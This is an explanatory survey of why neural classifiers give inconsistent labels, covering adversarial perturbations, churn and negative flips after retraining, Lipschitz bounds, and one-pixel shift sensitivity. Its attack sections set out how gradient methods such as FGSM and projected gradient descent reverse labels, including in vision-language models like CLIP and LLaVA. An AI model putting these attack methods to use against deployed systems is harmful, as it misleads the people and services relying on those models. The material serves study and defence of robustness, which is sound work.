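# Inconsistent predictions in neural classifiers: near-identical inputs with different labels, and labels that change after retraining

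## Classifiers, decision boundaries and two kinds of label change

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and assigns it one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Neural classifiers sort medical scans, detect malware and recognise objects in photographs, often with high average accuracy. They are also inconsistent in two ways. A classifier can give different labels to two inputs that a person cannot tell apart, and it can give the same input a different label after retraining.

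Researchers first described the two problems separately. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by optimisation, could make a network misclassify it. They called this property "counter-intuitive", as they had expected that a change too small to alter what object the picture shows would not alter the network's classification. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) gave the name churn to the changes in prediction between one version of a model and the next. They were concerned that users and other software must cope with every changed prediction, including the many that do not improve accuracy.

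### Scores, loss and training

For a problem with K classes, the network turns an input into K scores, and the label is the class with the highest score. Most networks also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The conversion keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

Training chooses the parameters. It needs a set of examples with known true labels and a loss function, which puts a number on how bad the network's output is for one example. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. That loss is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training tries to make the average over all N training examples small:

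$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here w stands for the parameters, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the i-th input and its true label. Training uses gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. The run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Many different parameter settings reach a similarly low loss, and the seed partly determines which one a run ends at. The loss also constrains the network's output only at the training examples, so its output between them is a by-product of fitting those examples.

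### What test accuracy measures

Engineers judge a finished classifier on a test set, labelled inputs that played no part in training. Behind the test set stands an average that nobody can compute exactly. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, write it as the risk of a classifier f,

$$r(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim p}\,[\,L(X,Y,f)\,]$$

that is, the expected loss on an input X with label Y drawn from the data distribution p. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Test accuracy estimates this average well when the test set is large and comes from p. Training lowers it because, by assumption, the training examples come from p as well. This same-distribution assumption underlies nearly every accuracy figure in the field, and it can fail as soon as somebody collects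 new inputs in a slightly different way.

Even when the assumption holds, high test accuracy is compatible with both kinds of inconsistency. Accuracy is an average, so inputs that almost never occur have almost no effect on it, even if every common input has one of them very close by. Accuracy also doesn't show which inputs are misclassified, so two classifiers with identical accuracy may fail on different inputs.

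### When the input moves and when the boundary moves

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so a point on a plane. Let the score of class A be $x_1 + x_2$ and the score of class B be 1. The classifier picks the class with the higher score, so it labels points above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ as A and points below it as B. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. Suppose the true class of the point (0.6, 0.5) is A. Its scores are 1.1 for A and 1 for B, so its margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is 0.1. A negative margin means that the classifier mislabels the input.

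This point can get the label B in two ways. The first is to change the input while the boundary stays fixed. Subtracting 0.06 from both numbers gives (0.54, 0.44), whose sum of 0.98 puts it on the B side. The second is to keep the input and retrain the classifier. If the new classifier gives class B a score of 1.15 instead of 1, the boundary moves to the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.15$. The original point (0.6, 0.5) has a sum of 1.1, so it is now on the B side.

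*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) illustrates model updates with much the same drawing, with a dashed line for the old model, a solid line for the new one, and a test input between them. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) has a similar toy picture, in which the new boundary cuts the error rate from 57% to 42% but misclassifies some points that the old boundary classified correctly. The same description applies to a real image classifier, except that the sheet of paper becomes a space with one dimension per pixel value and the line becomes a complicated surface.

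Margin and distance to the boundary are easy to confuse. Multiplying both scores in the example by ten raises the margin from 0.1 to 1 but leaves the boundary, and the point's distance from it, unchanged. How far an input can move before its label changes depends on both the margin and how steeply the scores change along the way.

A similar relation holds for retraining, but with changes in the output instead of the input. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) use the gap between a model's two largest class probabilities, which, unlike the margin, ignores the true label. They prove that two models can disagree on an input only if the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities is greater than the smaller of their two gaps. The smaller the gap, the smaller the change in output that can flip the label. *Mitigating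 Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) builds on a related idea and reduces new errors after an update by preserving the old model's margins.

A slight shift in the decision boundary does not explain every label change. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, and examined which new errors they remove. The inputs behind those errors were typically not close to the boundary, but their raw class scores showed a large deviation.

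### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Indistinguishable" can mean that a person sees no difference between two inputs, that some distance between them is below a stated threshold, or that a statistical test cannot separate two collections of inputs. The rest of this section uses distance, because distance is what an algorithm can calculate. For a perturbation $\delta$, the change added to an input, the two common choices are

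$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation in the two-number example has an L-infinity size of 0.06 and an L2 size of about 0.085.

With more coordinates, L-infinity and L2 distance can rank the same two changes differently. Take an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total), with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, so the faint change to the whole image is smaller by L-infinity but larger by L2. Reporting conventions can add confusion. Szegedy and colleagues searched for perturbations with a small L2 size but reported a per-pixel average.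 They divided the L2 distance by the square root of the number of pixels, which would turn the 2.8 back into 0.1.

Neither distance measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance on both measures, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

### What counts as an error on a perturbed input

Here h is the classifier, c is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the perturbed one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that published definitions of an adversarial example fall into three groups, depending on what they compare the prediction h(x′) with. The table gives their names for the definitions and shows when they give different results. In the last two columns, the classifier labels x correctly.

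| Definition | Error if | Perturbation repairs an existing mistake | True class changes, classifier follows | True class changes, classifier does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | error | error | no error |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | no error | error | no error |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | no error | no error | error |

All three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original and the perturbation leaves the true class alone. The second condition is reasonable for photographs with changes too faint to see, but it fails elsewhere. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of bits whose true label is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Flipping one of those bits in a "yes" string changes the true label, so a perfect classifier should change its prediction, but the first two definitions would count that as an error. They therefore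 recommend the error-region definition in general settings.

Wang and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition because true labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. They also object to measuring robustness by prediction change, since a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would score perfectly. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of a stated size, also follows the corrupted-instance definition. It makes sense only if the stated size is too small to change the true class.

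### Churn and negative flips

On the retraining side the definitions are simpler, because the input stays the same and so does its true label. Churn is the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write it for a finite sample S as

$$C(h_A, h_B) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[h_A(x_i) \neq h_B(x_i)]$$

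where the symbol **1** stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. No true labels appear in the formula, so engineers can measure churn on unlabelled data.

Churn treats every changed answer alike, and some changes are corrections. A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of negative flips among all test inputs. With $h_A$ for the old model, $h_B$ for the new one and $y_i$ for the true label, it is

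$$\text{NFR}(h_A, h_B) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[h_A(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h_B(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

A positive flip is a mistake that the new model corrects. The gain in accuracy from an update is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so two updates with the same gain can have very different negative flip rates. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy case in which two updates have the same effect on accuracy, but one changes one in ten predictions from correct to wrong and the other changes three in ten.

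Cormier and colleagues consider replacing a model that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91%. At best, the new model keeps all of the old one's correct answers and corrects its errors on a further 1% of inputs, so churn is 1% and there are no negative flips. At worst, the two models never err on the same input. The new model then gets 9% of inputs wrong that the old one got right and corrects another 10%, so churn is 19%. Churn can also fall anywhere between these extremes. It matters even when accuracy is the only concern, because it affects how many labels are needed to check that the update is an improvement. In the best case, every changed prediction is a correction, and labelling 10 of them is enough to show statistical significance. In the worst case, only 10 in 19 changes are corrections, and the check takes almost 1,000 labels.

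The 19% in the example is the sum of the two models' error rates, 10% and 9%, and churn can never exceed that sum. If two models give an input different labels, at most one of the labels is true, so at least one model is wrong about that input. Every disagreement therefore involves an error by the old model, the new model or both. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove this bound and credit a similar result to work from 2004, which called churn "disagreement". Two perfect models therefore have zero churn, but zero churn does not imply perfect accuracy, because a training procedure with no randomness, run twice on the same data, produces zero churn at any accuracy.

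With more than two classes, a new model can replace one wrong label with another, which adds to churn but not to the negative flip rate. Suppose the 91% model errs only on inputs that the 90% model also got wrong, but gives each a different wrong label than the 90% model did. Churn is then 10%, and the negative flip rate is zero.

Published negative flip rates aren't always directly comparable, because papers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all test inputs. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a study of language models, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide by the inputs that the old model got right. Irankhah and Arif (2026) do the same in *RAGFlip*, which covers search systems rather than classifiers. They replaced a keyword search method with a neural one and tested both on 3,452 questions. The old system found a relevant passage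 in its top ten results for 1,600 questions, and the new one failed to do so for 63 of those. They report this as 3.9%, but it would be 1.8% over all the questions. Dividing the rate over all inputs by the old model's accuracy gives the rate over the inputs it got right. The gap between the two rates is widest when the old model's accuracy was low.

Negative flip rates are hard to compare across datasets, because a model that makes few errors has little room for negative flips. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate, which is the negative flip rate over all inputs divided by the rate expected if the two models erred independently. For the models with 90% and 91% accuracy, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.09, or 8.1%, so the worst case of 9% gives a relative rate of about 111%. In their experiments the relative rate was always below 100%, which they attribute to the models having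 learned from the same data.

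## How a deliberately chosen small change reverses a label

For the classifier with two inputs, a line of algebra gives the smallest change that reverses a label. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and the shortest route to that line is to subtract 0.05 from both numbers, a change with an L2 size of about 0.071. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and nobody can solve for its decision boundary this way, so finding a nearby input with a different label takes a search. "Nearby" here means close by L2 or L-infinity distance, but in some well-known experiments the change is plainly visible.

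### Searching for the closest image with a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues set the search up as an optimisation problem. Take an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and choose a label l other than the one that the classifier f gives it. Then look for the perturbation r that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition only keeps every pixel within its legal range. The first is the hard one, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint, before the jump, of which direction leads towards it. The loss does give such a hint, since it changes gradually. So they dropped the condition on the label and added the loss as a penalty:

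$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\|_2 + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss here treats the wrong label l as if it were the true one, so lowering it makes l more probable. The number c sets the price of distance. If c is very large, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone, and the label stays as it was. If c is very small, the optimiser keeps lowering the loss long after the label has changed, and the perturbation ends up larger than it needs to be. The best value is the largest c at which the label still becomes l. (The paper asks for the smallest such c, which must be a slip, as that would favour larger perturbations.)

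The search fixes a value of c and minimises the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. It then checks the label, adjusts c and repeats. The gradients are calculated as in training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the pixels change. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, this procedure would find the closest image exactly. But a network's loss has many dips, so the search can settle in one that is not the lowest. The size of the perturbation it finds is therefore an upper bound on the smallest change that produces the label l, since a closer image with that label may exist.

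Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on several classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives each classifier's error on unaltered test digits and the average size of the perturbations that reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%. The sizes are per-pixel averages, not full L2 distances.

| Classifier | Test error | Average perturbation |
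|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extremely strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The perturbation sizes are more informative than the 0% figure, because the search continues until it finds an error. For the network with layers of 100 units, 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6, less than the distance from turning three black pixels white. Higher accuracy did not mean that a larger perturbation was needed. The network with the lowest test error needed about the same perturbation as the weakly penalised linear classifier, which made nearly five times as many errors.

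Random changes of the same size rarely change the label. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number from a bell curve to each pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it caused no errors in either of the two-layer networks, and with 0.3 it caused errors on only 4% to 5% of the digits. At a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial perturbations had a standard deviation of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth of that, and left no digit correctly classified.

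The effect was stronger on photographs. AlexNet, a network for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, classified a series of altered pictures as ostriches, although it had labeled the originals correctly. Over 64 examples, the perturbation averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Szegedy and colleagues reported that the search succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied. One was a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images without labels.

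### One step along the gradient

A search with repeated optimisation is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. With J for the loss on one example, w for the parameters and y for the true label, the perturbation is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(w, x, y)\big)$$

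The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so pixels with positive entries get brighter by ε and pixels with negative entries get darker by ε. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is exactly ε. Computing the perturbation takes only one backward pass through the network.

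The method fixes the size of the change in advance, whereas the earlier search minimised it. It also changes the image to make the true label less likely, without aiming for a particular wrong label.

This method often changes the label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later reported that one step with ε = 0.3 cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

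The MNIST figures come from changes of 0.25 to every pixel, which are easy to see but preserve the true class. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink", so people still read the digits without difficulty. In their photographic example, GoogLeNet, a larger network for photographs, changed its label after a much smaller step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

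### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues based the method on their argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Researchers had first guessed the opposite, that the cause was extreme non-linearity.

Consider a linear classifier with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit. Its score is the sum of the inputs after multiplying each by a weight, and suppose that every weight is either 1 or −1. An attacker may change each pixel by e at most. To raise the score, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is 1 and subtracts e wherever it is −1. Every pixel then contributes +e to the score, so

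$$\sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i \delta_i = e \sum_{i=1}^{784} |w_i| = 784e$$

Now suppose that the signs of the changes are random. Each pixel contributes +e or −e with equal probability, and most of the contributions cancel. The average total is zero. The variance of each contribution is $e^2$, the variances of independent contributions add up to $784e^2$, and the standard deviation is the square root of that:

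$$\sqrt{784}\; e = 28e$$

The two changes have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes, but the aligned one moves the score 28 times as far as a random one typically does. With e = 0.01, the aligned change moves the score by 7.84 and the random one typically moves it by about 0.28. If the score has to move by 3 to reverse the label, the aligned change is large enough, while a random change would have to move the score by more than ten standard deviations.

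A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. The aligned change now moves the score by 150,528e, and the random one moves it by about 388e. If e is one brightness step out of 255, the aligned change moves the score by about 590 and the random one by about 1.5. When the weights have equal size, the ratio between the two movements is always the square root of the number of inputs, here about 388.

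This arithmetic fits the experiments in which random noise was a poor way to find adversarial examples, since almost none of the noise points along the weights. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the same everywhere, so the first step is already the best possible one, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) proves that further steps add nothing. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues found that this step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

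Many deep networks consist of linear operations joined by very simple nonlinear functions, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 step by step along the direction of the gradient signs and plotted a maxout network's class scores. The scores formed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. At least along that line, adversarial examples occupied broad stretches. Szegedy and colleagues had instead pictured them as rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals.

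### Where the linear account falls short

The calculation gives how far a score can move, but a label changes only if that distance exceeds the margin. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If an image gets fifty times as many pixels with similar values and weights, an aligned perturbation moves the score fifty times as far, but the original score is also fifty times as large.

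They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. At each size they trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these are 0.16 and 0.155. The typical pixel therefore changed by practically the same amount, although the large images had about 51 times as many pixels. More inputs make an aligned change more effective than a random one, but they don't by themselves make an image easier to attack.

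Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on them ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right a weight near 1. Its score therefore differs by about 5,000 between the classes, and a change of e per pixel, aligned with the weights, moves the score by 5,000e. The boundary is halfway between the classes, so reaching it takes e = 0.5. That change turns the right half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes. So a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can be robust to small changes, but its weights have to rely on something that differs greatly between the classes.

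Tanay and Griffin observe that adversarial digits for linear classifiers need visible changes, which resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while adversarial photographs for deep networks need only a faint pattern that looks like noise. They find the first case hardly surprising and think it does little to explain the second.

Another objection to the linear account is that many networks are only piecewise linear: the input space divides into regions, and the scores are exactly linear within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised an algorithm that finds every border between regions along a straight line, and applied it to the line from a test image to its one-step adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, whereas both ends would lie in the same region if the linear account held literally. On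 one image set, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

Crossing many borders would matter little if the gradient stayed nearly the same across them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way to its adversarial version. They found an average error of more than 250%, which is strong evidence that the network is not nearly linear between the two images. The one-step method can still work with an inaccurate gradient, as long as enough of the signs are right for the total effect to increase the loss.

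The linear account explains well why small, coordinated changes can have large effects and random ones do not. It doesn't explain why photographs lie so close to the decision boundary. Explaining that also requires an account of the data and training.

### Repeating the step

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker should recalculate it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports results for the one-step method, which uses only the original gradient, on ImageNet, the photograph collection on which AlexNet was trained. The error rate was about 63% to 69% for changes of size 2 to 32. Making the change 16 times larger made little difference, as one would expect if the original gradient is a poor guide farther from the original image.

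Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. In the notation used above, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(w, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps, and α is the size of one step, smaller than the total allowed change ε. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image. At each step it computes the gradient at the current image, moves each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$. For L-infinity distance, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel was 0.50 in the original image and ε is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. Implementations also keep pixels within the valid range. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss, which is equivalent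 to descending on the negative of the loss.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with an allowance of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with an allowance of 8 on CIFAR-10. To test whether the attack depends on its starting point, they ran it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbed images that were far apart but had very similar losses. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step would never find them. Taking more steps was also more effective against a network trained to resist attack, whose accuracy was 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after twenty.

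*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also concludes that ordinary classifiers cannot be entirely linear over the distance a perturbation covers, because multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones.

Other attacks again look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes two of the best known. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation together with a stand-in for the margin, much as Szegedy's search minimised the size together with the loss. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, steps towards it, and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

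A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because another attack might succeed. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, its creators used it to re-evaluate 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. In eight cases the drop was more than 30 percentage points.

### Bounds that rule errors out

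Proving that no small perturbation can reverse a label takes a bound that covers all of them at once. Szegedy and colleagues proposed one based on Lipschitz constants. A layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_k$ if no perturbation r of its input, whatever its direction, changes its output by more than $L_k$ times the size of r:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\|$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the function that layer k computes. When one layer feeds the next, the bounds multiply, so the whole network has a constant of at most $L = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$. A common type of layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. For this type, $L_k$ is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

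The bound becomes a guarantee once it is combined with the margin. A movement of the score vector by a distance d changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. If a correctly classified input has the margin g, no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can reverse its label. A small L therefore excludes nearby errors, provided that the margin isn't small as well.

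For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of these bounds, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 793,000. With a margin of 10, the guarantee would cover perturbations up to an L2 size of about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one brightness step in one colour value, has an L2 size of 0.0039, over 400 times as large, so the guarantee covers no change that can be made to such an image.

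However, a large product does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because a network reaches it only if every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together multiply both inputs by 1. In a real network, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Only a successful attack shows that a nearby error exists, and whether there are errors between the proven distance and the smallest successful attack remains unknown.

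### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Current models without a defence still fail in this way, some at the smallest change that an ordinary image file can hold. The clearest case is CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP can classify images by scoring a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the highest-scoring one. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for such models, reports that a perturbation of at most 1/255 per colour value is enough to overturn CLIP's prediction. That size is now a standard test. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it, with ten steps of projected gradient descent, to compare defences on nine image datasets.

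In *FPT-Noise* (2025), a defence raised CLIP's average accuracy under the ten-step attack at 1/255 by 52.41 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.12 points. Unless the attack improved the defended model's accuracy, it must have lowered the undefended model's by more than 50 points. Weak defences fail as the perturbation grows. In *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), CLIP with a simple test-time defence fell to single-digit accuracy by 4/255, averaged over twelve datasets. Training on adversarial examples works better. Four ImageNet classifiers trained that way kept between 42% and 62% accuracy at 4/255 in tests that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

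An attacker can alter the images given to vision-language models in the same way. These models answer questions in words, so they are not strictly classifiers, but the attack's effect can still be measured by counting wrong answers. *PDA* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, with perturbations from 2/255 to 8/255. Without a defence, the model's accuracy fell steadily as the perturbations grew.

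Newer models lost a smaller but still large share of their scores in *PA-Attack* (2026). With a change of size 8/255, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 73.3% to 57.0%, and InternVL2-8B's fell from 62.5% to 43.4%. At the same size, the older LLaVA-1.5-7B lost an average of 84.9% of its score across four tests. Because the tests differ, these figures do not establish that the newer models are more robust. The attack also targets only the part of the model that encodes the image, so an attack on the whole model might do more damage.

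An attack's success also depends on where in the image the change falls. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used 50 images containing text, and an undefended model had correctly answered a question about each one. The attack could change only the lettering and a two-pixel border around it, by up to 8/255. Sixty steps of projected gradient descent produced wrong answers for 25 of the 50 images. On the 21 images that allowed a comparison, the success rate was 38 percentage points higher than when the attack changed an equal area away from the text. Further steps and one restart on the images the model still answered correctly raised the overall success rate from 50% to 64%, so the 50% figure partly reflected how long the attacker searched.

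All these attacks use the model's gradients, which an outsider can compute only if the model's parameters are public. The measured rates therefore don't apply directly to commercial models with secret parameters, although an adversarial example made on one model can also work on another.

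## Label changes from ordinary small variations and newly collected images

The attacks described so far search for a change that makes a classifier err. A label can also change without any search, when a camera moves slightly or a video advances by a fraction of a second. Accuracy can also fall on new photographs collected by the same procedure as the old ones. Slightly shifted images and neighboring video frames are "indistinguishable" in the sense that they look alike to a person. Because newly collected photographs show different objects, the word can only mean there that the two collections are statistically alike.

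### Shifting a photograph by one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and used four methods to make pairs of images that differed by one pixel in position or size.

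For the first kind of pair, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the 224 by 224 pixels that most such networks expect, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. For another kind, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They also tried filling the background with colours from the photograph's edge, and enlarging the photograph by one pixel while keeping its position fixed. Using the prediction-change definition of an error, they counted every change of label, whether or not the original label was right.

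With the cropped squares, one version of ResNet-50, a widely used network, changed its label for 14% of the images, and the older VGG16 changed its label for 5%. On the black background, the rates were 29% and 11%. Versions of the same two networks from another software library changed about 6% of labels for crops and 18% to 20% on black. The shift was fixed in advance, so these rates are for an arbitrary tiny movement, and an attacker who could choose among many movements would change more labels.

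The networks never saw shrunken photographs on black backgrounds during training, so the figure of nearly 30% needs careful interpretation, as Azulay and Weiss themselves point out. The cropped squares are the fairer test because training used the same kind of crops. The rate for those was 5% to 14%.

### Why a convolutional network is sensitive to position

Most networks subsample their filter responses, keeping, say, every second one and discarding the rest to save computation. Whether a response is kept depends on whether it falls on an odd or an even position, so moving the image can change which responses are kept. If every layer only slid filters over its input, moving the image would just shift the pattern of responses, and the total or average that many networks take over all positions before choosing a class would stay the same.

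The table shows a single response of 1 at each of these steps. The example is from Azulay and Weiss, with one row added for subsampling without a blur. The right-hand pattern is the same response after the image moves one pixel to the left.

| Operation | Original | Moved by one pixel | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second response | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
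| Blur the responses instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Blur, then keep every second | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Then replace values below 5 with 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

Without a blur, the response disappears from the original image but remains in the shifted one. Signal engineers call this kind of error aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, avoiding it requires sampling at least twice as often as the fastest oscillation in the signal. Blurring removes the fast oscillations, so the totals agree again. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as the threshold in the last row, that can bring the fast oscillations back.

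Subsampling accumulates over the layers. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the combined factor is 60, so only one in 60² (3,600) of the possible shifts is certain to leave the totals unchanged. Azulay and Weiss attached simple classifiers to the intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels at the early layers, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if subsampling is the cause. More direct evidence comes from a small network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without subsampling. Shifts never changed its labels, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the same kind of network with subsampling.

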